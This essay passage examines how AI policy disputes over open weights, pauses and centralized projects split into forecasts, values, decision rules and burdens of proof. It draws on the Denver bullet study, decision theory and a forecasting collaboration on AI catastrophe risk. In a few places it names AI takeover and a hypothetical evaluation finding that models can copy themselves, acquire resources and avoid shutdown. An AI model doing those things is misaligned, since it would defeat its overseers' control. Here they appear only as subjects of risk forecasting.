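In a 1976 study, Hammond and his colleague Leonard Adelman separated facts from values in a real political dispute. In 1974 the Denver police had decided to replace their round-nosed handgun bullets, which they thought too often failed to stop a person from shooting back. The police chief recommended a hollow-point bullet. He said it would flatten on impact, and so stop people more effectively, penetrate less and be less likely to ricochet. Opponents, including the American Civil Liberties Union and minority groups, said that these were outlawed dum-dum bullets and that they caused worse injuries. One proposed law, *Ordinance to Prohibit the use of hollow-pointed ammunition by Denver Police* (1974), would have banned them. There were public hearings, and both sides appealed to ballistics experts.

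According to Dhami and Mumpower, the disputants argued about the merits of particular bullets and so confused what a police bullet should accomplish with what each bullet physically does. Policy makers were judging ballistics without being qualified to, while ballistics experts were making policy judgments and doing it poorly. The dispute over open weights looks a lot like this.

Hammond and Adelman first found that three properties of a bullet mattered to the policy makers: its stopping effectiveness, the probability that it would cause serious injury, and the probability that it would harm bystanders. Ballistics experts then rated the bullets on each property. Hammond and Adelman weighted these ratings equally and identified a bullet that was more effective at stopping people than the standard one and less likely to injure them or threaten bystanders. The police department and the City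 Council accepted it, and the police put it into use.

Adelman later described the division of labor as a general method, in which policy makers should make the value judgments, technical experts should make the factual ones, and an explicit calculation should combine them. In Ana and Ben's terms, experts would supply the forecasts, elected officials would supply the badness weights, and the sum would follow from those inputs.

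Equal weights are also a value judgment, and a debatable one. The experts' ratings for serious injury and for harm to bystanders were almost perfectly correlated, so weighting all three properties equally gave what was nearly a single property about two thirds of the total weight. Someone concerned mainly with the safety of police officers could have objected. But the new bullet was better than the old one on all three properties, so it would have scored higher under any positive weights. The weights could affect only which new bullet was chosen. Denver could replace its ammunition without settling how much an officer's safety is worth compared with a suspect's, largely because the new bullet was better on every count.

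A critic might also complain that the experts' ratings were never free of values, since somebody had to decide which injuries count as serious. Mazur, Marino and Becker (1981) address this in *Separating Disputes over Facts from Disputes over Values*. They argue that it is enough to remove blatantly evaluative statements from the factual ones. Values may stay mixed in with the facts if all the contending groups share them, or if they are too subtle to affect a practical decision. This is a sensible standard for a swap calculation. Ana and Ben agree about how bad misuse is, so a shared value judgment in the definition of misuse wouldn't make them disagree. But they need to state their views on concentration of power separately, because their values differ on it.

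Hammond and two co-authors later argued more generally, in *Making Better use of Scientific Knowledge*, that people who don't use explicit, analytical methods to deal with scientific uncertainty fail to separate fact from value, and that this wastes knowledge and causes unnecessary dispute. Denver fits the argument, but it is one success, reported by the people who invented the method. It shows that the method can help, but not how often it would. Acceptance by the police and the council also doesn't mean that the original objectors were satisfied.

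The most important difference between the Denver dispute and AI disputes is that somebody could measure the consequences in Denver. By 1973 a federal agency had commissioned the US Army's ballistics laboratory to study what police bullets do to the people they hit. The National Institute of Law Enforcement and Criminal Justice's *An Evaluation of Police Handgun Ammunition* compared factory-loaded cartridges by their potential to incapacitate, using a model of how handgun bullets disable a person. A laboratory can fire the same cartridge a hundred times, but nobody can rerun the release of an AI model to count how often it leads to a takeover. The line for misuse is the most like ballistics, because researchers can test whether a model gives useful help with a dangerous task. For takeover and concentration of power, experts would mostly supply judgments, and Ana and Ben could each find well-qualified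 people who share their numbers.

The effects of Denver's choice also didn't depend on how other cities responded, whereas the effect of merging American AI projects depends partly on what China does next. Denver could have changed its ammunition again if the new bullets had disappointed, but a developer can't recall model weights after releasing them. The police and the council also had the authority to put the result into practice, while no single body decides for every AI developer in every country.

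AI disputes may sometimes, like Denver's, have an option that both sides prefer to leaving things as they are. Suppose the company considers letting vetted universities and small firms run its model under contract, without publishing the weights. Ana and Ben both expect this to raise the risk of misuse by 0.1 points, lower the risk of concentrated power by 0.5 points and leave the risk of takeover unchanged. The total is −7 with Ana's badness weights and −37 with Ben's, so both prefer this option to keeping the model private, though Ben would still rather have the full release. Unlike the Denver bullet, this option is worse on one count, misuse. But anyone who shares their forecasts and considers misuse 30 percent as bad as takeover should prefer it to keeping the model private if they consider concentrated power more than 6 percent as bad as takeover.

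## What a split into forecasts and values leaves out

Unlike Ana and Ben, most people don't write down their forecasts and badness weights, so a researcher may have only a record of what they supported, opposed or paid for. Several sets of forecasts and weights can fit that record.

### What choices reveal about beliefs

Suppose Nadia thinks an AI takeover is 10 percent likely and gives it a badness weight of 100, while Viktor thinks it is 20 percent likely and gives it 50. Both have an expected harm of 10, so they would make the same sacrifice to eliminate the risk, or to halve it. Someone who only watched them vote and donate couldn't tell that Viktor thinks a takeover is more likely or that Nadia thinks it would be worse. Their choices would differ on a measure that both expected to raise the risk by one percentage point, because it would add 1 to Nadia's expected harm and 0.5 to Viktor's.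 But to interpret that difference, the observer would first have to know that both had forecast a one-point increase.

In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), the statistician Leonard Savage seemed to show how to infer people's beliefs from their choices. He proved that if a person's choices among bets obey certain axioms, a single scale of values and exactly one set of probabilities will account for them. For example, if you would rather win $100 when it rains than when it's sunny, we can infer that you think rain is more likely, but only if $100 is worth the same to you in either weather.

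The economist Robert Aumann questioned that assumption in a letter to Savage, published as Aumann (1987), *Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971*. He imagined a man whose wife needs a dangerous operation. The man can bet $100 on her survival or on a coin toss. Even if he thinks her chances are exactly even, he may prefer to bet on her survival, because the money would mean little to him if she died. An observer using Savage's method would wrongly infer that he thinks she is more likely to live than die. Economists call this problem state-dependent utility, since the value of a prize depends on the state of the world in which it is received. The problem is extreme for bets on AI takeover. Winnings may be useless after a takeover, so someone who turns down generous odds on one could still expect it to happen.

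Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (1990) showed in *State-Dependent Utilities* that the problem remains even when a person's choices satisfy all of Savage's axioms. Here is a simplified version of their currency example. A woman is indifferent between winning a dollar if the government wins an election and winning a dollar if the opposition does. A researcher who assumes that a dollar is worth the same to her either way infers that she gives each side a 50 percent chance. But suppose a dollar will buy 100 yen if the government wins and 200 yen if the opposition does. She is then also indifferent between winning 100 yen in the first case and 200 yen in the second. A researcher who assumes that a yen is worth the same to her either way infers that she thinks the government is twice as likely to win. Her choices are consistent with both inferences, so they can't show which researcher is right.

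Each state of the world contributes its probability times the value of what happens in it, so doubling a state's probability and halving the values in it leaves every choice unchanged. Mongin notes in *The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts* that infinitely many pairs of probabilities and values can represent the same preferences. To match Nadia on every possible bet, Viktor would also have to adjust his values for a world without a takeover. He gives that world a probability of 80 percent and she gives it 90, so everything in it would have to matter 1.125 times as much to him as to her.

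Karni, Schmeidler and Vind propose a solution, described by Mongin, that resembles a swap calculation. Researchers would ask people what they would choose if they held a given set of probabilities. The answers isolate people's values, so the researchers can then infer their actual probabilities from their actual choices. Mongin worries that people may be unable to make sense of preferences based on probabilities they don't hold. The same worry applies to asking an opponent of open weights what she would want if she shared a supporter's forecasts.

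The simpler reply is to ask people for their probabilities and score them when events allow. A common scoring method counts an event as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't, and penalizes the forecaster by the square of the error. Someone who believes an event is 20 percent likely expects a penalty of 0.16 if she says so and 0.17 if she says 10 percent, so she does better by reporting what she believes. Researchers can score forecasts only for the earlier steps toward a takeover, so for the takeover itself they have to rely on what people say. *Do bets reveal beliefs?* argues that any complete solution to the problem of state-dependent utility needs preferences that go beyond choices. Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, argues that the problem can be solved even when the person choosing can't influence the uncertain event, which most of the literature denies.

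### Combining the forecasts and values of a group

The bullet study in Denver suggested having experts supply forecasts and elected officials supply weights for how bad each outcome would be. But experts disagree with each other, and so do officials. If a group averages its forecasts, averages its weights and multiplies the results, it sometimes arrives at a policy that every member opposes.

Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, illustrate this with two gentlemen who have agreed to a duel that either can back out of. Each values winning at 1, no duel at 0 and losing, which is fatal, at −5. Each is at least 85 percent sure that he will win, so the duel is worth at least (0.85 × 1) − (0.15 × 5) = 0.1 to him, and both want to fight.

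The first gentleman puts his own chance of winning at 85 percent and the second puts it at 15, so their average forecast is 50 percent. Whoever wins, one man gets 1 and the other gets −5, so the average payoff is −2. With these averages, the duel is worth −2 and calling it off is better, even though both gentlemen prefer to fight.

Other methods run into the same conflict as averaging. Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs and Values*, considered any procedure in which the group's beliefs depend only on its members' beliefs and its values only on their values. They added two conditions that sound harmless: the group should hold any belief that all its members share, and it should never choose an option when another would suit its members better. They proved that the only procedures that always meet these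 conditions take the group's beliefs from a single member, whom they call a dictator. Mongin (1995), in *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation*, reached similar results in Savage's framework. Under a stronger requirement to follow unanimous preferences, even a dictator fails unless the members have the same probabilities or the same values. These theorems carry technical conditions, and some groups' opinions happen to line up in a way that avoids the conflict, but a panel on AI policy can't count on that.

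The most popular solution is to deny that a group must do whatever its members unanimously prefer. In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, written in 1997, Mongin (2015) argues that a policy maker isn't bound by a preference that everyone shares if they don't also agree on the reasons for it, a situation he calls spurious unanimity. Each person may still be rational, with good reasons that contradict everyone else's.

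Gilboa and colleagues propose a narrower requirement, that society should follow a unanimous judgment only on choices where everyone agrees about the probabilities. They prove that this requirement holds exactly when society's probabilities and its values are each a weighted sum of its members', so a group that accepts it can still combine its members' probabilities separately from their values. They claim only that society can't justify the duel by pointing out that both men want it, not that the duel should be stopped.

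This kind of agreement could easily occur in AI policy. Suppose Iris and Paul both sign a petition for a centralized AI project. Iris wants AI development to slow down and thinks there is an 80 percent chance that the project would slow it. Paul wants development to speed up and thinks there is an 80 percent chance that the project would speed it up. If each scores the preferred result at +1 and the other at −1, the project has an expected value of +0.6 for both of them. A poll would record two supporters, though they disagree about the project's likely effect and about which effect would be good.

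| | Iris's values | Paul's values |
|---|---|---|
| Iris's forecasts | +0.6 | −0.6 |
| Paul's forecasts | −0.6 | +0.6 |

Iris and Paul both support the project, but Iris would oppose it if she adopted only his forecasts or only his values. She would support it again if she adopted both. Good evidence about the effect of a merger would also end their agreement by turning one of them against the project.

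Not every agreement between people with different forecasts is like this. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, suggest testing whether any single set of beliefs would lead everyone to prefer the option. The duel fails this test because the first gentleman will fight only if his chance of winning is above five sixths, and the second only if the first man's chance is below one sixth. Iris and Paul's agreement also fails, because she supports the option only if a slowdown is more likely than not, and he supports it only if a slowdown is less likely than not. The agreement on an inspection regime with no downsides passes, because the two people who put the chance of AI catastrophe at 50 percent and 0.5 percent would each still want inspections at the other's probability.

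The trouble over bets is also relevant here. In *The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts*, Mongin shows that the conflict between separate beliefs and unanimous preferences disappears if values can depend on the state of the world in any way. But then choices no longer determine anyone's probabilities, so there are no identifiable forecasts to combine. He finds that a limited form of the conflict returns under a compromise that does determine the probabilities.

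### Values in the standard of evidence

Before researchers can make a forecast, they have to decide when the evidence is good enough to support a claim. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that this decision depends on values. Evidence never proves a scientific hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has judged the evidence strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. For example, Rudner thought we should demand far more evidence for the claim that a drug contains no lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than for the claim that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective.

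A simple formula shows how the costs of mistakes set the standard. Suppose a company must decide whether its model is too dangerous to release. If wrongly withholding a safe model costs *B* and wrongly releasing a dangerous one costs *H*, it should withhold the model when the probability of danger is above

*B* / (*B* + *H*).

That threshold is 50 percent if the mistakes are equally bad, and 5 percent if a wrong release is 19 times as bad. If two evaluators both think there is a 20 percent chance that the model is dangerous, one could report "no convincing evidence of danger" while the other reports "not shown to be safe". The difference comes from *B* and *H*, though the reports look like conflicting findings.

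The philosopher Richard Jeffrey answered in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956) that scientists needn't accept or reject hypotheses. They can report probabilities and leave decisions to the people who will bear the consequences. Jeffrey pointed out that the same hypothesis may matter to many decisions, and that an error may do far more harm in some than in others, so there is no single standard of evidence for a scientist to apply. On his view, both evaluators in the example should report 20 percent. Rudner had anticipated this answer, arguing that anyone who reports a probability has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is correct. Jeffrey replied that someone can be 20 percent confident of something without also deciding to accept a claim about their confidence.

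Jeffrey's advice works well for the final report, but the philosopher Heather Douglas showed that many judgments come before it. *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) discusses her example of research on whether dioxins cause cancer. Pathologists who examined the same slides of rat livers at different times disagreed about which showed tumors. Somebody had to classify the borderline slides, and any probability later calculated from the data depends on those classifications. Calling a borderline slide malignant risks a false alarm and perhaps needless regulation, while calling it benign risks missing a danger to the public.

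Tests of AI misuse involve similar choices. In a hypothetical trial, 40 novices attempt a harmless laboratory task that resembles a step in making a pathogen. Eight of the 20 who use an AI model succeed, compared with four of the 20 who don't. By the usual statistical convention, this difference is too small to count as significant. A developer could truthfully announce that the trial found no significant effect, even though the success rate doubled. The evaluators also have to decide what counts as success, such as whether to include a novice who almost finishes, and how closely the task should resemble the dangerous one. Publishing the raw results lets readers apply their own standards to some of these decisions, but they can't change the choice of task.

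In *Science, Policy, and the Value-Free Ideal* (2009), Douglas distinguished two roles that values can play. They may help decide how much evidence is enough, which she considers legitimate, but they must not take the place of evidence. A researcher who demands stronger proof of safety because a pandemic would be terrible is doing the first. If she concludes that the model is dangerous because she dislikes the company, she is doing the second. (Whether people's factual beliefs tend to follow their values is a separate, empirical question.)

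Even when values play a legitimate role in a forecast, they can spoil a swap calculation. Suppose a forecaster's best estimate is that a release would raise the risk of misuse by 1 point, but she reports 2 to be safe. Multiplying that by a high weight for how bad misuse would be counts her caution twice. Someone who borrows her forecast but keeps his own weights has unknowingly taken on some of her values. The best remedy is probably to ask forecasters for the number they would want to be scored on, then show how it changes when the evaluators resolve the borderline cases differently. If those changes switch the policy between net beneficial and net harmful, the parties need to discuss the cases directly. Otherwise, the values inside the forecast don't matter much to the dispute.

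### The same inputs with different decision rules

The calculation for Ana and Ben used expected value, but people don't have to decide that way. Two ministers could agree on every forecast and every value and still disagree about a pause because they use different decision rules.

Suppose they both think that without a pause there is a 90 percent chance of a future worth 100 and a 10 percent chance of a catastrophe worth 0. A pause would cut the chance of catastrophe to 2 percent, but the delay would reduce the value of the good future to 90. The expected value is 90 without a pause and 88.2 with one, so a minister who goes by expected value opposes the pause.

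The other minister gives more weight to bad outcomes because he dislikes risk. In *Risk and Rationality* (2013), the philosopher Lara Buchak worked out a rule for such people. It starts with the value of the worst outcome, which is guaranteed, and adds each possible improvement multiplied by a function of the chance of getting it. Expected value uses the chance itself, while a risk-averse person uses something smaller, such as its square. Using the square, the second minister values going ahead at 0.9² × 100 = 81 and a pause at 0.98² × 90, or about 86.4, so he supports the pause.

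| Rule | Without a pause | With a pause | Preferred option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 90 | 88.2 | No pause |
| Buchak's rule, with squared chances | 81 | 86.4 | Pause |
| Lowest chance of catastrophe | 10% | 2% | Pause |
| Best worst case | 0 | 0 | Neither |

The last two rows are both versions of precaution, but they lead to different results. A rule that considers only the worst possible outcome can't settle whether to pause, because catastrophe remains possible with or without the pause. A rule that minimizes the chance of catastrophe favors the pause, even if the delay cut the good future's value to 10, which few people would accept.

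Whether an intervention counts as helpful or harmful depends on its expected outcomes, so the ministers can agree that this pause is expected to do harm and still disagree about adopting it.

The second minister's caution could be counted among his values: if he dreads catastrophe so much, he could score it below 0. This can work for a single choice, but not for every pattern of choices. The forum post *Rabin's Paradox* reports that about 90 percent of undergraduates would refuse a coin toss that could win them $110 or lose them $100. Most people would presumably accept one that could win them $1 billion or lose them $1,000. But people who would refuse the first toss however rich they were can't accept the second if they follow expected value and each extra dollar matters to them no more than the last. Refusing the small bet every time means that each further $110 is worth at most ten elevenths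 as much as the $110 before it. Even an endless series of those gains would be worth at most 11 times the first $110, and losing $1,000 would hurt more than that.

Buchak thinks it can be rational to care about the spread of possible outcomes as well as their average. Defenders of expected value reply that people who violate its axioms can be led, one reasonable-looking step at a time, into a plan they would have rejected at the start. Someone studying a policy dispute can add the decision rule to the swap calculation as a third input, alongside forecasts and badness weights, without settling this argument. In the example, the ministers have the same forecasts and values, so swapping those changes nothing, but swapping their decision rules reverses both conclusions.

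### Who has to prove what

Many arguments over a pause or a release are about the burden of proof. One side says developers must show a model is safe, and the other says critics must show it's dangerous. Neither demand has an obvious place in an expected-value calculation, which compares the options without treating one as the default.

Sometimes the burden of proof depends only on how bad each kind of mistake is. Someone who thinks releasing a dangerous model is 19 times as bad as withholding a safe one will, by the formula for withholding a model, block any model with more than a 5 percent chance of being dangerous. She will say that the developer has to prove the model is safe. Her opponent may accept the 5 percent threshold if he agrees with her about how bad the two mistakes are.

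When people have no forecast they would stand by, the burden of proof determines what happens while everyone waits for better evidence. The Cosmos Institute essay describes activists at PauseAI who want to ban training runs above specified thresholds until alignment is solved. Under that rule, the largest projects stay stopped for as long as the uncertainty lasts. The essay contrasts these activists with writers such as Dean Ball and Tyler Cowen, who think it is practically impossible to predict the next few years of AI with any certainty, and that rules made now could bind society to bad predictions. On their view, developers are free to continue in the meantime.

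Both sides warn of mistakes that are hard to undo. Critics of early rules warn that regulations are also hard to undo once governments have agreed on them, so a preference for reversible mistakes doesn't settle who should carry the burden of proof. The parties would still have to forecast how quickly a legislature could repeal a bad rule, or whether a worldwide authority created to enforce a pause would ever give up its powers. They could also agree in advance on what evidence would end a pause or stop a release, which matters more in practice than who has to make their case first.

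Some disagreements about the burden of proof would remain even then. A civil-liberties lawyer may believe that people are entitled to publish software unless the government can show that it will cause harm, even if she expects this rule to lead to slightly worse results. She objects to how the government makes the decision. A researcher could try adding "the government forbids publication without proof of harm" to the list of outcomes and asking her to give it a badness weight. That works if she is willing to trade the right against other harms, but not if she thinks no reduction in risk could justify violating it.

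## Opposed forecasters and researchers working through their disagreement

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute paid 22 people to write down their forecasts and spend eight weeks arguing about whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues reported the results in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* in March 2024, and a revised version appeared in the journal *Risk Analysis* in December 2025.

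The project was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together, often under a neutral moderator. Each has to describe the other's view fairly, and they try to agree in advance on what evidence would change their minds.

### Eight weeks of argument

The project followed the institute's 2022 tournament, in which AI experts gave a median estimate of 3 percent for the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100. Superforecasters, people with outstanding records of predicting events, gave a median of 0.38 percent, and neither group persuaded the other. Some readers suspected that the superforecasters had never heard the case for AI risk made well.

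So the institute recruited 11 skeptics and 11 "concerned" participants. The skeptics, nine of them superforecasters, had put the probability of extinction below 1 percent in the tournament. The institute expected the concerned participants to put the probability of existential catastrophe above 10 percent. This group consisted of AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the field, and the institute began its search for them with suggestions from staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project.

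The median skeptic worked for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31. They argued on a private forum and in one-on-one video calls every two weeks, where each had to summarize the other's position, but their forecasts barely changed.

| Chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
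| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

Even the fall from 25 to 20 percent had little to do with the skeptics. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them, but three of the six said they did so because governments and the public had started to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. Another's forecast fell partly because they had moved some probability from existential catastrophe to AI takeover. The institute counted only extinction or a permanent collapse as an existential catastrophe, so its definition excluded a takeover that left most people alive.

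The disagreement doesn't seem to come from misunderstanding. In a final survey, each side listed the other's best arguments much as the other would have. Concerned participants knew that the skeptics thought killing everyone would be very hard, and skeptics knew that the concerned participants thought nobody had worked out how to align powerful AI. Rosenberg and colleagues allow that there may be a deeper kind of understanding that takes longer to reach.

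Scholars in other adversarial collaborations also describe limited changes in belief. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34 percent reported that someone's beliefs had shifted, 24 percent reported no shift, and 41 percent gave answers too complicated to count as either. Many of those collaborations could run an experiment, whereas the 22 forecasters had nothing they could test within their eight weeks.

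### How the institute scored cruxes

Since nobody could check a forecast for 2100, participants looked for events by 2030 that would change their minds about it. They and the staff came up with about 250 ideas. Participants spent about ten minutes on each of the 33 most promising and about an hour on each of four. For each event, they estimated how likely it was and how likely they would consider a catastrophe if it happened. The institute then calculated how likely they should consider a catastrophe if the event didn't happen.

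The first score, called value of information, measures how much someone expects to learn from the answer. In the report's example, a concerned participant puts the risk of catastrophe at 25 percent and thinks there is a 20 percent chance of some reassuring event. If it happens, her estimate drops to 6.2 percent. If it doesn't, her estimate rises to 29.7 percent. The two possibilities have to average out to her current estimate:

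(0.2 × 6.2) + (0.8 × 29.7) = 25.

If they averaged less than 25, she would already expect to become less worried, and she should lower her estimate now.

The institute scored these changes on a logarithmic scale, which amounts to measuring uncertainty by its entropy. For a probability *p*, that is

*H*(*p*) = −*p* log<sub>2</sub> *p* − (1 − *p*) log<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*).

Entropy is 0 when someone is certain and 1 when they think the chances are even. At 25 percent, it is 0.811. The participant's entropy would fall to 0.335 if the event happened and rise to 0.878 if it didn't, for an expected value of 0.769. She therefore expects the answer to reduce her entropy by 0.042, or about 5 percent of her uncertainty. Learning whether the catastrophe would occur would remove all of it. For the median concerned participant, the best question on the list was about as informative as this one. For the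 median skeptic, the best question would remove nearly 10 percent of the uncertainty.

A skeptic can't expect to move nearly as far in percentage points. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1 percent can't consistently think there is more than a 10 percent chance that some piece of news will raise it to 1 percent, because a 10 percent chance of a 1 percent risk already accounts for the full 0.1 percent. No question could therefore have made the typical skeptic expect a large change in percentage points.

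The second score, value of discrimination, measures how much an answer would narrow the gap between two people. The best question by this measure was whether METR or a similar group will conclude by the end of 2030 that the best models can devise ways to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. METR, then called ARC Evals, tests AI models for dangerous abilities. The question ranked first for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a skeptic and a concerned participant.

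The report calls the pair with the median score Blake and Yael. Blake thinks there is a 15 percent chance of such a finding, and Yael 31.5 percent.

| | Blake (skeptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| If evaluators find the abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| If they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

The institute combined their two probabilities for the finding into a single estimate of about 22 percent and used it to weight the two possible gaps. By its logarithmic measure, the answer to this question, their best shared crux, should reduce their disagreement by only 5.35 percent, which the institute translates into a gap of 21.48 points. Simply averaging the gaps gives about 21.7 points, a reduction of 4.5 percent.

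Blake and Yael would also move closer only if the evaluators found no alarming abilities, because Yael would worry less while Blake's view would hardly change. If the evaluators did find such abilities, both would worry more, but the gap between their estimates would grow in percentage points. New evidence can therefore widen a disagreement even when it is about facts. Other skeptics would react more strongly than Blake, with the median skeptic's estimate rising from 0.1 to 1 percent.

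No single question was likely to close so large a gap. Participants didn't say how they would react if several surprising things happened together, so all the evidence up to 2030 could narrow the gap by more than the 5 percent. Still, the figure suggests that one alarming test result is unlikely to end the argument.

### Disagreement about what counts as evidence

The questions that would change each group's forecasts most were about the views of people they trusted. Among events that would be known by 2030, skeptics would learn most if superforecasters became much more worried about AI, and concerned participants would learn most if at least three of five named alignment researchers halved their estimates of the risk. The researchers' change would lower the median concerned participant's forecast to 6 percent, but seven of the nine skeptics who answered that question wouldn't change theirs.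 It was the worst question on the list for bringing the groups together, as the median pair expected to disagree about 10 percent more once they knew the answer.

If people whose judgment you respect change their minds by 2030, they have presumably seen something that would change yours too, so participants probably weren't planning to simply copy their colleagues. A skeptic who thinks alignment researchers judge evidence badly doesn't have this reason to follow them if they change their minds.

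This stemmed from a disagreement about how to predict unprecedented events. Skeptics thought that many things would have to go wrong in sequence before humanity died out, and that such sequences usually stop partway. Concerned participants thought that a long sequence of things would have to go right for humanity to survive. Both groups agreed that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. Skeptics thought it was the claim that a species hundreds of thousands of years old would disappear within a century, while the concerned group thought it was the claim that people would go on living safely beside something much smarter than themselves.

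This is still a disagreement about forecasts, though not about any particular fact a laboratory could look up. It resembles the earlier problem of how much evidence is enough, but nobody showed that the groups set different standards because they feared different mistakes. Rosenberg and colleagues say they don't know why people prefer one way of reasoning to the other, and suggest professional training, personality and social incentives as possible causes. They also mention research on motivated thinking, where people's wishes shape their beliefs. The study didn't measure anyone's values, so it can't rule that out.

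### A wider list of outcomes and a longer window

The two groups' forecasts were much closer when the institute, at a participant's suggestion, asked for the chance that AI would cause any of several bad outcomes over the next 1,000 years. The list included extinction, a 50 percent fall in the human population, and a fall in average well-being to below 4 out of 10, with separate entries for misuse and for AI systems acting against human wishes. The median skeptic said 30 percent and the median concerned participant said 40 percent.

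The institute both added milder outcomes and extended the period by about nine centuries, so this comparison alone does not establish that the original dispute was mostly about the definition of catastrophe. Other answers in the report make it possible to separate the effects of the two changes.

| Outcomes and period | Skeptics | Concerned | Gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction or permanent collapse by 2100 | 0.12% | 20% | 19.9 points | 167 to 1 |
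| AI kills over 60% of humanity within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% | 31 points | 32 to 1 |
| Any outcome on the wider list, before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% | 27.4 points | 4.6 to 1 |
| Any outcome on the wider list, within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% | 10 points | 1.3 to 1 |

The wider list shrank the ratio 36-fold, and the longer window shrank it another 3.5-fold. In percentage points, the wider list made the gap larger, and only the longer window narrowed it. The ratio suits someone who wants to know whether the skeptics consider the danger negligible, while percentage points suit someone multiplying each probability by a badness weight. As with Ana and Ben, how much of the narrowing each change explains depends on the measure, and it could also depend on which change came first.

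The longer window matters because the groups expect the listed outcomes at different times. Concerned participants gave a median probability of 35 percent to those outcomes before 2100, 3 percent in the following century and 1 percent in the eight centuries after that. The skeptics' medians were 7.6, 12 and 20 percent. Each median was taken separately, so they don't add up exactly to the totals. When asked in what year AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, the median concerned participant said 2045 and the median skeptic said 2450. Three of the 11 skeptics said it never would.

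The median skeptic saw a 90 percent chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95 percent of economically relevant domains by 2100, slightly above the concerned group's 88 percent. But some skeptics thought the last few percent would take far longer, as the hardest driving situations have for self-driving cars. They also expected robotics to lag behind, and they gave a 20 percent chance that people would develop powerful AI this century but not use it widely.

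People who give similar estimates of total risk can also be worried about different dangers. For the period before 2100, the median concerned participant put the chance of AI intentionally causing human extinction at 12 percent, while the median skeptic put it at 0.02 percent. But the skeptics put the chance of a large fall in well-being caused by people misusing AI at 4 percent, twice the concerned group's figure. Someone who fears misuse and someone who fears extinction by a hostile AI could both report a 10 percent risk of "severe harm from AI" and still support different safeguards.

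People can also disagree about which period to consider. A person who cares equally about every century might see little practical difference between a disaster in 2060 and one in 2600. Another might oppose a costly pause today and leave the later disaster to people who will understand the technology better. The second person is partly forecasting that later generations will be able to cope.

The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledged in its summary that its definition of AI takeover might not match people's intuitions about which futures are good or bad. One reader commented that he found the focus on extinction confusing. He broadly shared the concerned group's probabilities but thought extinction perhaps five times less likely than extremely bad outcomes from AI. The wider list would include many of those outcomes but would still exclude a permanent dictatorship whose subjects rated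 their lives at 5 out of 10.

### From estimates of risk to views on policy

One skeptic thought that a 1 percent chance that 60 percent of humanity would die called for the same policy response as a 25 percent chance, because "both forecasts easily cross the threshold of being 'too damn high'". Another skeptic said that for people like him, a 1 percent risk was high.

As with p(doom), whether the first skeptic is right depends on how much harm the policy does. With 8 billion people alive, cutting the risk by a fifth would save an average of 240 million lives for someone who starts at 25 percent and 9.6 million for someone who starts at 1 percent. Both should accept a policy that did this but caused a million deaths, but only the person who starts at 25 percent should accept one that caused 50 million. The skeptic's remark is convincing for audits and safety tests, and less so for a long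 halt to AI development. It came from one participant, so it doesn't show how many skeptics would support strong measures.

The institute included a few policies among its possible cruxes. One was an enforced international agreement, by 2030, to stop AI capabilities research for at least six months. The median concerned participant thought this 5 percent likely and would put the risk of catastrophe at 9 percent if it happened, compared with about 22 percent if it didn't. The median skeptic's estimate of the risk would fall from 0.10 to 0.09 percent if it happened.

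Most participants based these numbers on what they would believe about the world if they learned that a pause had happened. That news would be evidence about much more than the effect of the pause itself. It might mean, for example, that Washington and Beijing had learned to cooperate. Similarly, seeing everyone on the street carrying an umbrella is a reason to expect rain, even though handing out umbrellas wouldn't cause it. So although the numbers look like the conditional forecasts in a swap calculation, they don't establish that both groups expected a pause to help.

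The same problem can make a helpful policy look harmful. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of AI regulations that reduce the risk but pass only because AI has become frightening. A forecaster who learns that they passed may become more worried and still think they were a good idea. To find out whether a forecaster thinks a pause would raise or lower the risk, an interviewer would have to ask about two worlds that are identical up to the day of the decision, one with a pause and one without.

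The conditional answers were also unstable. When concerned participants spent ten minutes considering how likely existential catastrophe would be if AI killed large and increasing numbers of people in two separate incidents by 2030, their median estimate was 37 percent. When they spent an hour on a version of the same question, it was 17 percent, lower than their starting estimate without that condition. Several concerned participants had also expected new policies to make little difference to their forecasts, although government attention to AI was the main reason some of them had just become less worried.

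A larger limitation is that the institute picked participants because their forecasts were far apart, so the size of that gap can't show how often people disagree about AI because of their forecasts. If it had recruited 11 supporters and 11 opponents of open weights, the two groups might have given similar estimates of catastrophe. It also gave everyone one definition of existential catastrophe and never asked how bad the other outcomes would be, so there are no badness weights to swap between the groups. Participants didn't have to say whether companies should release model weights, whether governments should merge AI projects, or whether a pause would do more good than harm, so we don't know whether they disagreed about those policies. The study is good evidence that a large disagreement about risk can persist through weeks of patient discussion under a shared definition.

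### Two groups of researchers with opposite expectations

The *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* teams also struggled to identify near-term disagreements. In July 2025, one author from each team attended a workshop with Nicholas Carlini, who later brought the teams together. The teams spent two days looking for strongly held disagreements about the next few years and were surprised to find none. This led to their joint article in Asterisk.

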